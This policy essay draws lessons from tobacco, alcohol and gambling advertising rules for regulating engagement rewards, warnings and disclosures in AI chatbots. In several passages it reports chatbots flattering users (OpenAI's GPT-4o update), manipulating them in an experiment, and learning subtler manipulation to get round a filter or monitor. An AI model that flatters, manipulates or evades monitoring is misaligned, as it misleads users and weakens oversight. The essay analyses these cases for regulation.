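Cigarette companies learned to make a brand recognizable without its name. The European Union banned tobacco sponsorship of international events in 2005, but Philip Morris kept funding Ferrari's Formula 1 team. In 2007, vertical stripes resembling a barcode replaced the Marlboro logo on the cars at most races. Researchers call this alibi marketing, which means promoting a brand through a color, shape or other familiar element instead of its usual logo.

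Ferrari said the barcode was simply part of the car's design. It pointed out that the pattern changed every year and that Philip Morris held no legal rights to it. Grant-Braham and Britton, in *Motor racing, tobacco company sponsorship, barcodes and alibi marketing*, checked this against tobacco companies' internal documents. They found that similar stripes had appeared beside the Marlboro name in 1972 and in place of it in 1993. The modern barcodes occupied the same positions on the cars and drivers' clothing as the old logos. British American Tobacco, a rival of Philip Morris, described such substitute logos in its documents as "as close as legally possible to the brand logo".

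This is strong evidence of the design's purpose, but the researchers did not test whether viewers thought of Marlboro when they saw it. The sponsorship later moved further from the cigarette brand. *Philip Morris International's Formula 1 Sponsorship-Linked Marketing* (Dewhirst, Lee and Czaplicki, 2023) reports that a new brand, Mission Winnow, appeared on the Ferraris in 2018. A Philip Morris executive said it had "nothing to do with brands or products", but the company had registered the name as a trademark for use with tobacco products.

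Alcohol companies can use a simpler method, which is to advertise an alcohol-free drink that shares a beer's name. Ireland banned alcohol advertising on the playing area at sports events from November 2021. *Alcohol branding during rugby union matches in Ireland* (Critchlow and Purves, 2023) counted 481 appearances of alcohol brands on or around the pitch in highlights of 14 rugby matches played after the ban. About 78% were for Guinness 0.0 or Heineken 0.0, and the rest showed a beer brand's logo with no mention of the alcohol-free version. The study had no matching count from before the ban, so it does not show whether total exposure fell.

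Advertisements for alcohol-free drinks may also promote the same brands' alcoholic drinks. Bartram, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescents' Exposure to Zero‐Alcohol Advertisements and Attitudes and Consumption Intentions Towards Alcohol*, showed four such advertisements to 382 Australians aged 15 to 17. Those who had seen an advertisement before scored 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale of intention to drink that brand's alcoholic products. But teenagers who already like a brand are more likely to remember its advertisements. The researchers also found no link between where teenagers had seen such advertising and their intention to drink alcohol in general.

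Norway solves this problem by restricting every product that carries an alcohol brand. This also prevents companies from using a familiar name to promote a safer drink, which matters if some people would buy it instead of beer. Lithuanian courts rejected a similar proposal because they saw too little evidence that consumers connect alcohol-free drinks with the alcoholic drinks that share their brand. A compromise would allow advertisements for alcohol-free drinks whose names no alcoholic drink uses. Few existing products would qualify, since *'Zero-alcohol' products and the guise of responsibility* reports that 94 of the 100 best-selling alcohol-free beers in Great Britain belong to alcohol brands.

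Italy's 2018 gambling law, known as the Dignity Decree, bans indirect as well as direct advertising, but bookmakers have kept their branding in view by promoting news sites. In *Loopholes and logos*, Heath, Torrance and colleagues (2025) found nine "decoy brands" in highlights of five matches from the 2024–25 season of Serie A, Italy's top soccer league. Eight were on pitchside boards and one was on a shirt sleeve. They included LeoVegas.News and bet365scores.it, which combined a bookmaker's usual branding with an ending that suggests news or scores. The addresses led to basic pages of sports news, but anyone who typed the main part of the name into a search engine could find the betting site.

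Five highlight shows are enough to prove that the practice exists, but not how much advertising the law removed. Advertising for a different risky product can also fill the space left by the law. Torrance and colleagues report that cryptocurrency and trading apps began sponsoring Italian soccer after the gambling companies' ordinary logos disappeared.

The law firm DLA Piper argues that Italy should repeal the ban, because companies that cannot advertise openly will find less transparent routes. This reasonably describes what happened, but it does not show that the public sees more gambling promotion than it would without the ban. Italy has instead begun to close the loophole. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Online gambling* (2026), a government decree ended tax deductions for betting companies' sponsorship of their news sites. This makes the practice more expensive without banning it.

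Companies can use even safety messages to promote their brands. Italy requires licensed gambling companies to run responsible gambling campaigns, and AGCOM, the communications regulator, has stressed that these must not be brand promotions in disguise (SBC News, 2026). A public body could avoid the problem by running the campaigns itself at the companies' expense.

### Do advertising bans feed illegal gambling?

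The third kind of substitution is by customers, and opponents of bans on gambling advertising rely heavily on it. When Italy announced its ban in 2018, the president of the soccer club Genoa said it would only help illegal betting (Taipei Times, 2018). *Malta MEP warns online gambling ad ban could boost illegal market* (Wong, 2026) reports that Peter Agius, a Maltese member of the European Parliament, made the same argument against an EU-wide ban in June 2026. Italian clubs earned money from betting sponsors, and Malta licenses many online gambling companies. These interests are a good reason to ask for data, though they do not make the claim false.

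The claim is plausible, because advertising helps customers recognize licensed companies and illegal ones can ignore the ban. The gaming lawyers' association IMGL says unlicensed companies already account for a large share of the gambling promotion people see on social media. But a total ban also makes illegal companies easier to spot, because any bookmaker that advertises is breaking the law. Italy's decoy brands weaken this benefit by keeping licensed companies' logos in view.

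Illegal advertising also exists where licensed companies can advertise freely. Britain's Gambling Commission sent advertisers 260 cease-and-desist notices under gambling law between January 2025 and February 2026. That figure measures enforcement, so it could rise because illegal advertising has grown or because the regulator is looking harder.

Illegal play is difficult to measure. Surveys depend on people knowing which sites are illegal and admitting that they use them. Counts of visits to illegal sites miss people who hide their location, and do not show how much each visitor bets. The illegal share also depends on whether it is measured by gamblers or by losses, so opposing sides can report different figures and both be correct. If 90 gamblers each lose £50 a month on licensed sites and 10 each lose £450 on illegal ones, illegal sites have 10% of the gamblers but half of the losses.

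A rising illegal share of gambling does not prove that gamblers moved to illegal sites. If gamblers lose £900 million on licensed sites and £100 million on illegal ones, the illegal share is 10%. If a ban then cuts licensed losses to £700 million and nothing else changes, the illegal share rises to 12.5%, although illegal gambling has not grown. The opposite mistake is to assume that a fall in licensed gambling means nobody moved. After Spain's decree, licensed companies opened fewer new accounts, but the regulator's figures cannot show whether the missing customers chose not to gamble or went to an illegal site.

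Torrance and colleagues found that neither Italy nor Belgium has produced the outcome data needed to show whether a near-total ban reduces harm or mainly redirects companies' activity. The Netherlands has banned untargeted gambling advertising since July 2023, but the Dutch study in their review measured compliance with age rules, not where gamblers placed their bets. It found that 92.7% of advertisements from companies with online licenses complied. Since the ban, the Netherlands has also tightened deposit limits and raised gambling taxes, and either change could drive heavy gamblers to illegal sites.

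The best evidence that some customers do go elsewhere comes from Australia, which bans sign-up offers. In interviews with 20 young adults, almost half said they had used such offers, which Torrance and colleagues think probably came from offshore companies. Twenty people are too few to estimate a national rate, and seeking a banned bonus is different from moving because of an advertising ban.

The risk that a ban will move gambling to the illegal market is therefore real, but it has not been shown to outweigh the benefits. If a pound lost on an illegal site does twice as much harm as a pound lost on a licensed one, a ban stops being worthwhile when half of the reduction in licensed losses moves to illegal sites. Anyone who opposes a ban on these grounds should have to estimate both the relative harm and the share of losses that would move. A government can also lower that share by acting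 against illegal companies. According to the House of Lords Library (2026), Britain has set up a taskforce on illegal gambling and is consulting on a ban on advertising and sponsorship by unlicensed companies.

### What could move under an AI rule

An AI developer can replace a banned reward with a similar one. If a rule prohibits training on thumbs-up clicks, the developer could train on whether users return the next day, or on a simulated user's predicted ratings. Switching rewards costs much less than moving a television campaign to billboards, because the company already has the data.

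The displacement formula can measure the result. In a hypothetical controlled test, a chatbot trained on clicks gives 10 harmful replies in every 10,000, a version with no engagement reward gives 4, and one trained on return visits gives 7. Removing the click reward could have reduced harmful replies by 60%, but replacing it with a reward for return visits reduces them by only 30%, so half of the benefit is lost. A different substitute might do less damage. In the experiment on flattery and approval, people rated a flattering chatbot more highly but did not talk to it for longer. Regulators should ask for tests of both the reward a company is giving up and the one it plans to use next.

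When a filter blocks one form of persuasion, the model's output can also shift to a subtler one, much as Marlboro's name became a barcode. A filter might block a reply that tells a gambler to place another bet, but allow one that, an hour before kickoff, praises the gambler's skill at picking underdogs. This can happen without anyone planning it, as when the simulated booking chatbot learned subtler manipulation once a filter blocked its lies. Counting banned phrases would miss the change. A better test is to show people whole conversations, without telling them which model wrote each one, and ask what the model is encouraging the user to do.

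Users who dislike a restriction can move to a less restrictive app or run a downloadable model on their own computer. A developer cannot update a copy that someone has already downloaded, so later safety rules may never reach it. Running a model takes some skill and equipment, which limits how many people will do it, but a small company can run one for them and sell access.

Even a little migration can cancel much of a rule's benefit. Suppose an app has 100,000 users, each of whom receives 10 harmful replies a month, and a rule reduces this to 4. If 10% of users move to an app where they each receive 40 a month, the total falls by 24% instead of 60%. If more than about one in six move, the total rises. The users who leave may also be the most attached to their companions, so an average for the original app's users could underestimate the harm to those who move.

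There is little evidence on how users actually move between companion apps. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, which created an opportunity to study where its young users went. Researchers would need to follow the same people across apps, starting before the rule took effect. Some teenagers will have stopped using companion apps, some will have given a false age and others will have switched, and a fall in Character.AI's traffic would not distinguish between these groups. Growth at a rival would not be enough evidence of switching either, since the rival might have been growing anyway.

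The closest comparison is from Twitch, a live-streaming site that banned streams of unlicensed gambling in 2022. Torrance and colleagues describe a study which found that weekly gambling streams fell by 63.2% among the streamers the ban targeted, but traffic to the banned gambling sites did not fall meaningfully. Some viewers may have found other routes to those sites, or most of the sites' customers may never have come from Twitch. In either case, Twitch's figures alone would have overstated the ban's effect.

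The risk that users will move to another app is a reason to remove the harmful part of a product and keep as much of the rest as possible. Users have little reason to leave an AI companion because it stops begging them to stay, but they have a strong one if it suddenly becomes cold or forgets months of conversation. Before a national rule takes effect, a company could test whether users would move by making the change for a random group and asking volunteers with and without the change to share a record of the apps they use. If those who lose a feature spend an hour less in the original app and 50 minutes more in one with fewer restrictions, the company's own records will show a reduction of an hour, but total use will have fallen by only 10 minutes.

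## Deciding what warnings and disclosures can do

A warning doesn't change the product, so it gives users little reason to switch apps. Warnings are also easier to pass into law than bans. Some warnings have changed what people do, but others have had no visible effect. Many of the notices that chatbots must now show resemble the ones that failed.

### Anti-smoking messages on the air and on the pack

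In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, applied its Fairness Doctrine to cigarettes. The doctrine required stations to air both sides of controversial issues, so a station that ran cigarette commercials had to give significant time to the case against smoking. Stations ran roughly one anti-smoking message for every three cigarette commercials. Health charities such as the American Cancer Society supplied many of the anti-smoking messages.

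American adults smoked an average of about 4,280 cigarettes each in 1967 and about 3,990 in 1970, a fall of 7%. State tax rises and growing awareness of the health risks probably account for some of the decline, but the economist James Hamilton estimated in 1972 that anti-smoking messages had reduced smoking much more than advertising had increased it.

The 1971 broadcast ban also ended most of these anti-smoking messages, because stations had to run them only if they aired cigarette commercials. By 1973 average consumption had risen again, to nearly 4,150 cigarettes per adult a year. Cigarette companies had offered to leave the air before Congress made them, and they may have benefited overall because the ban removed their critics' messages along with their own commercials. The loss of those messages, like the shift of advertising to print and billboards, may help explain why the ban did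 so little. A duty to warn should therefore not depend on whether the promotion it answers continues.

Later evidence also supports campaigns and warnings. *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions* (Akter, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covered 476 studies of tobacco policies. After mass campaigns, the odds of quitting were 17% higher and the odds of being a smoker were 14% lower. After health warnings on packs, the odds of quitting were 86% higher. If 5% of smokers would otherwise quit in a year, an 86% rise in the odds would bring that to about 9%.

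The figure for warnings comes from only six studies, with a margin of error from 28% to 169%. About three-quarters of the studies in the whole review were observational, so other policies may explain some of the effects. Akter and colleagues did not find that warnings alone reduced the share of people who smoke, though that share changes slowly even when more smokers quit.

A randomized trial published by Noel Brewer and colleagues in 2016 gives a smaller but more reliable estimate for pictures. The researchers put labels on the cigarette packs of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. Some packs had pictures of smoking's effects on the front and back, and the others had only a text warning on the side. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% in the text group. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for at least a week. Every participant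 already knew that smoking was dangerous, so a warning can work without telling people anything new, provided they can't easily overlook it.

### "When the fun stops, stop"

A body funded by bookmakers introduced Britain's best-known gambling message, "When the fun stops, stop", and for years printed "fun" in larger letters than the rest. The psychologist Philip Newall and colleagues tested the message in online experiments. In one, 506 people with experience of sports betting decided whether to accept a series of small bets. They accepted 41.3% of the bets when the message was on the screen and 37.8% when it was not. The difference is too small to show that the message encourages betting, but the experiment found no sign that it protects bettors. The industry replaced the slogan with "Take time to think", and Newall and colleagues found no convincing benefit from that message either.

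More specific wording did somewhat better on a real gambling site. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths studied about 1.6 million sessions on online slot machines, where a message appeared after 1,000 games in a row. The original message told players how many games they had played and asked whether they wanted to continue. The new one added that few people play so many, that playing longer does not improve the chance of winning, and that a break often helps. The share of players who stopped at once rose from 0.67% to 1.39%, so nearly 99% of those who saw the new message kept playing. The site changed the message for everyone, so something else may have caused some or all of the increase.

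Unlike the gambling slogans, the anti-smoking messages and pack warnings were written by health charities or governments, named a particular harm, and were hard to miss. The slot-machine message was specific and prominent, but it came after 1,000 games, when only the most persistent players remained. These comparisons can't separate the effect of authorship from that of content or timing, but two experiments with chatbots each isolate one of these factors.

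### The notices California and New York require

New York's and California's companion chatbot laws both rely partly on telling users that they are talking to a machine. New York's rule is in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), and California's is in *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
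| In force from | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| All users | A notice at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues | A notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human |
| Users the company knows are minors | Same as for other users | A notice that the chatbot is AI, and a reminder at least every three hours that it is not human and to take a break |
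| Who can enforce the notices | The attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation |

The law firm Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that SB 243 does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, and suggests that cautious companies notify all users. California also requires companies to warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. New York's notice only has to say that the user is not communicating with a human, so it does not prompt users to take a break.

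The California reminder appears only after three hours, so a 15-year-old who talks to a companion for two and a half hours every night never triggers it, despite spending more than 17 hours a week with the companion. SB 243 also doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so a company could restart the clock after a short pause. A limit based on total time in a day would close both gaps.

An earlier version of SB 243 went further. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis written for an April hearing, the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. It would also have required regular outside audits and extended the three-hour notice for minors to adults. The law that California enacted in October kept a notice about what the chatbot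 is but includes none of these provisions.

### Do reminders reduce attachment?

The New York lawmaker Alex Bores explained the theory behind the notices in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He said that people start to treat a chatbot as human even when they know it is AI, and that a reminder interrupts their growing emotional attachment. This is a sensible guess, but it assumes that the attachment depends on people forgetting the chatbot is AI.

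American researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute that assumption. In MSUToday (2026), they report no clear evidence that reminding people a chatbot isn't human stops them from forming attachments. Several studies have found that people who feel close to a chatbot already know this, as Fraser and colleagues also note. Some users may confide in a chatbot because it is a machine. Campos-Castillo says in The Independent that people expect a machine not to judge them, tease them or turn a whole school against them. Reminding these users that no human is listening could lead them to confide more and become more attached.

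Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that someone who turns to an AI companion out of loneliness may feel worse when reminded that it is not a person. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Campos-Castillo mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. One case cannot show that reminders cause such thoughts. Their paper is an opinion piece, not an experiment, so the harm they fear is as untested as the benefit that legislators expect. They do not reject all reminders, and they call for research on wording and timing.

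A company could supply much of that evidence. It could randomly assign adult users to different reminders, such as a notice that the companion is AI, a suggestion to take a break, or a suggestion to contact a friend. It should measure distress over the next hour, as well as time spent and dependence over several months. In New York every group would need the legal notice, so a test there could compare only different wordings of the notice and additions to it. In California a company could also include adults who receive no notice, as long as its chatbot would not mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human.

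Some people need to know whether they are talking to an AI, especially on the phone or when a stranger contacts them. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes that an AI system should always say it is an AI when a user directly asks. This would help people who are unsure without interrupting those who have chosen to role-play. It would not reduce attachment in people who already know they are talking to an AI.

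### Saying what the chatbot is trying to do

The clearest evidence on content comes from politics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. A third saw no label. Another third saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, modeled on the European Union's rule, in effect since August 2, 2026, that users must know when they are dealing with AI. The rest saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for the policy using facts and evidence and to hide that goal.

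Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw the AI label. Knowing the chatbot's instructions cut the rise to 6.3 points. The AI label failed because it told people what they already knew. Even without it, at least 98% realized that they were talking to a chatbot. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterward, so they had not missed it.

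This is strong evidence against relying on identity notices, because the two labels had the same position and timing and the chatbot behaved identically. It is weaker evidence for any particular replacement, because the longer label revealed the goal, the method and the concealment together, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered. People also saw the label only once, and they may stop noticing a message within days even if it makes them suspicious at first.

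An engagement reward is also harder to disclose than an instruction. A user who reads "This chatbot's instructions are to argue for a higher minimum wage" knows exactly what to watch for. "We trained this chatbot partly on user feedback" is true, but it sounds like good customer service. A more useful notice would describe a test result, such as "In our tests, after we trained this chatbot on user ratings, it agreed more often with users who were wrong." Nobody knows yet whether such a notice would change how people respond, but a regulator could test it with the method Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used.

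### A warning at the moment of manipulation

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment at the MIT Media Lab on the timing of warnings. The researchers asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. At ten fixed points, the chatbot tried to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them, favoring one hotel or encouraging them to share confidential client names. A separate AI model monitored the conversation and, for some participants, an animated dog barked when the model detected manipulation.

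The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 30. They measured how often each group followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions:

| Protection | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, which users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, which users had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

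Only the dismissible warning made a statistically significant difference. In one choice, the chatbot favored a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings. Half of the unprotected group (about 15 people) picked it, compared with 13% of the group with dismissible warnings (about four people).

Briefings may still have some effect, because both briefed groups also followed fewer suggestions and groups of 30 are too small to detect a moderate effect. The dismissible warning did not clearly beat the one that required an answer. The safer conclusion is that a warning can work without forcing the user to do anything, which matters because people are more likely to keep using a tool that doesn't delay their conversation.

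The warnings changed people's choices but did not make them better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the groups did not differ reliably. Flattery was especially effective. People followed 77% of the suggestions that came with it and flagged only 4% of those messages.

A longer study of ordinary use found nearly the reverse. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flags problems such as flattery and overconfidence. After two weeks, nearly all of them reported being more aware of AI's risks, but this did not necessarily lead to a discernible change in behavior. One participant did report putting less emotion into messages after noticing how much the chatbot flattered them. The tool used a small label that users had to click for an explanation,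 which is much easier to ignore than a barking dog. The two studies also measured different behavior, so prominence may not explain the whole difference. Together they are a good reason to judge a warning by what people do, since the less effective tool would have scored higher on a survey of awareness.

False alarms could limit what warnings achieve outside the laboratory. In the group with dismissible warnings, the monitor caught about nine of the ten planned manipulations but also raised about four other alarms. Participants therefore saw 13 warnings in 28 replies, and nearly a third were probably unnecessary. They tolerated this for half an hour, but over months many people would stop reading the warnings. The main result counts only manipulative suggestions, so it does not show whether the warnings also put people off good advice.

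### A first step that leaves the reward in place

The case for disclosure is mostly practical. A notice costs little to add and lets adults keep every feature. In the United States, a plain factual notice is also usually easier to defend in court than a limit on what a chatbot may say, although the Constitution limits compelled messages too. Regulators can require a notice without first settling which rewards cause harm. When users lack information, such as whether a company paid for a recommendation in an answer, disclosure addresses the problem directly.

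Even some opponents of warnings accept that last point. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, supports labels on paid content but expects people to click away other warnings unread, as they do cookie banners. ITIF also opposes mandatory break reminders and time limits. The experiments support its criticism of identity labels, but the fall in compliance in the MIT experiment counts against its broader claim that warning labels give no meaningful protection.

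The stronger objection is that a notice leaves the engagement reward in place. Suppose a chatbot gives users 10,000 harmful suggestions a month and they follow 1,000 of them. If warnings reduce the share they follow by a quarter, as in the MIT experiment, they follow 750. If the company instead removes the reward and this halves the number of harmful suggestions, they follow 500. With both measures, they follow 375. The MIT experiment covered trip planning and office work, and the reduction could be much smaller for someone deeply attached to an AI companion.

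Continued training could also make the warning less effective. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot had no information about which label people saw, so it could not adapt. A company that shows warnings and keeps training on thumbs-up clicks would reward replies that win approval despite the warnings. The model could then learn to get around the monitor, as the simulated booking chatbot got around its filter.

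In September 2026, California went beyond reminders for minors and enacted time limits on their chatbot use (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). For adults, a legislature that can pass only a disclosure rule should at least choose one with some evidence behind it. It could require companies to state what they trained the chatbot to achieve, and to show a brief warning when a reply encourages harm or presses the user to stay. An outside body should write the warning and disclosure wording and test it on users, including lonely ones, before the rule takes effect. The rule should also require a second test after a few months of use, and set a date for considering limits on the reward itself if people have stopped responding to the warning.

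## Changing the training reward and checking the change

Marketing laws restrict cigarette advertisements themselves because nobody can regulate how a copywriter thinks them up. But an AI company chooses what its training rewards, and a rule can restrict that choice. The rule could require the company to leave engagement measures out of the reward, subtract a penalty when output encourages harm, or replace users' immediate reactions with later or more considered judgments. Or it could leave the training unchanged and block the release of any version that does more harm in tests. OpenAI's faulty ChatGPT update of April 2025 is the best-documented case for judging these options.

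### The flattering update

That spring, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward. In its post-mortem, OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

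*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose which version of the update to release. The New York Times report draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions and gave some users the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. The winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day. Engagement therefore influenced the update twice, during training and again when OpenAI chose between versions.

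The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and found it too eager to praise users and keep them talking. OpenAI's written principles for the model already discouraged sycophancy, but the company's release process included no test for it, although Anthropic had built one in 2022. OpenAI's managers had to weigh good scores and happy trial users against a few testers' sense that something was off, and they released the update on April 25.

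Users began complaining immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The post-mortem also mentions more serious behavior, such as fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

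The restored version, from late March, was also too flattering, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indicated at the time. In August the company introduced a less flattering default model, GPT-5.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when user trials look good. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up clicks, which the post-mortem calls a useful signal.

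Commercial pressure soon returned. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with people. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for February 13, 2026, about 0.1% of users still talked to it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimates at 100,000 people. A rule on rewards has to withstand this kind of demand long after the original embarrassment has faded.

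### Leaving engagement out

The HH episode shows that a ban on engagement rewards must cover the choice of which finished version to release, as well as every engagement measure used in training. If a company trains 20 versions without any engagement reward and then releases the one with the highest daily return rate, it is still optimizing for return visits.

GPT-4o was probably trained on other forms of user approval besides thumbs-up clicks. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, it learned from users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on such signals did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. If that is right, the training mostly made the model more popular, and banning only thumbs-up data would have missed much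 of the problem.

Even a complete ban would leave some flattery in place. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three sycophancy tests on each of three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, after each stage of their training. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then on example answers, and then, in the preference stage, on pairs of answers marked as better and worse. In all nine comparisons, the model was already at least 92% as sycophantic before the preference stage as after it. The preference stage increased sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

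On the test of personal advice, most of the sycophancy came from the training text and the example answers. OLMo 3's sycophancy score rose from 53% to 84% after it learned from examples, and then to 88% after preference training. On another test, the same model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during a final training stage, which rewards verifiably correct answers and does not depend on users' approval.

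These results don't show that engagement rewards are harmless. The models learned from published sets of paired answers, which may favor flattery less than clicks from a chatbot's own users do. The controlled experiment with validation-seeking users also showed that an engagement reward can make a model more lenient. But Yang and colleagues give a good reason not to accept the removal of an engagement reward as proof that a chatbot is safe. The company should also check its example answers for flattery and test the finished model.

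A company banned from training on clicks could still read them. Its staff could look through the answers that received a thumbs-down and correct any factual errors. This is slower than adding the clicks to the reward, but it keeps most of their value for safety.

### Penalizing harm

A company could instead keep the engagement reward and subtract a penalty:

objective = engagement − (weight × harm)

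Suppose a gambler asks a chatbot whether to try to win back the night's losses. Engagement is the probability of a thumbs-up, and harm is a score from 0 to 1 given by an automatic checker. The table shows the objective for three possible replies at three weights:

| Reply | Engagement | Harm | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go for it" | 0.80 | 0.50 | **0.75** | 0.55 | −0.20 |
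| "Only you know your limits" | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.69 | **0.65** | 0.50 |
| "Stop for tonight" | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** |

With a weight of 0.1, open encouragement still scores highest, so training with the penalty would teach the chatbot to encourage the gambler. With a weight of 0.5, a vaguer reply that does less harm scores highest. The sound advice scores highest only when the weight is above 1.

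The more harmful of two replies gets the higher reward if the weight on harm is less than its extra engagement divided by its extra harm. "Go for it" has 0.10 more engagement and 0.40 more harm than the vague reply, so it gets the higher reward at any weight below 0.25.

The necessary weight depends on the user. A more desperate gambler might approve of "Go for it" 95% of the time and of "Stop for tonight" only 20% of the time. At a weight of 1.2, which is enough for the first gambler, "Go for it" would score 0.35 and "Stop for tonight" 0.20. If a company sets the weight using average users, harmful replies could still score highest for the people who most want to hear them.

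Changing the weight on harm can't correct for harm that the checker misses. If the checker gives "Only you know your limits" a harm score of zero, that reply scores 0.70 at every weight, higher than the sound advice. Earlier experiments with penalties and filters had similar limitations.

A law should not prescribe the weight of the harm penalty in the training reward. A weight of 1 means nothing until someone defines the units of engagement and harm, and a company could halve the penalty's effect by halving its harm scores. It is better for the law to limit how often the finished model encourages harm, including among higher-risk users, and let the company find a weight that meets that limit.

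### Asking for a more considered judgment

Users' ratings would be a safer reward if people preferred good advice. The journal version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse the person's behavior or to disapprove of it.

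People who talked to the flattering version became 25% more convinced than the other group that they were in the right, and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. In the two experiments with imaginary quarrels, willingness to make amends fell by 28% and 21%.

The study compared praise with disapproval because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the preference may therefore be a dislike of criticism. The study also measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did. OpenAI's trial of HH partly fills that gap, since its users did return more often.

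Waiting before asking for a rating might help. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, some users sent personal messages that the chatbot had written and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". They might have given the draft a thumbs-up an hour earlier. A company could ask users a week later whether they followed the advice and were glad they did, and use those answers as the reward. But many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the flattering chatbot as fair or objective, and someone who still believes that a week later will still approve of its advice.

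Delayed surveys can also understate harm, because users who were harmed may be less likely to answer. Suppose a chatbot's advice helps 900 users and harms 100. If 20% of the users it helped answer the survey, but only 5% of those it harmed do because many have stopped using the chatbot, the company receives 180 good reports and 5 bad ones. The advice then appears to harm fewer than 3% of users, when it harms 10%.

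Research on social feeds better shows what considered judgments can change. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all these tweets in random order and answered whether they wanted to see more like each one.

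The engagement ranking chose angrier tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the tweets vary). Participants liked its selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets 0.18 less than the recent ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking increased time spent on the platform, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

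Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

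The same problem could affect a chatbot. Someone who has quarreled with a sister may still want to hear, after careful thought, that the sister is to blame. Considered judgments can protect users from their own impulses more than they protect other people. Milli and colleagues got a better result by using hostility to break ties between tweets that a reader wanted equally. This suggests combining the ratings users give a chatbot later with a penalty for harm.

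Companies may worry that users will spend less time on their platforms. When Meta tested partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users control by describing what they want. A less drastic change can reduce time spent by much less. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 American election. The alternatives used language models to find and promote posts that were, for example, compassionate, informative or likely to appeal to both parties.

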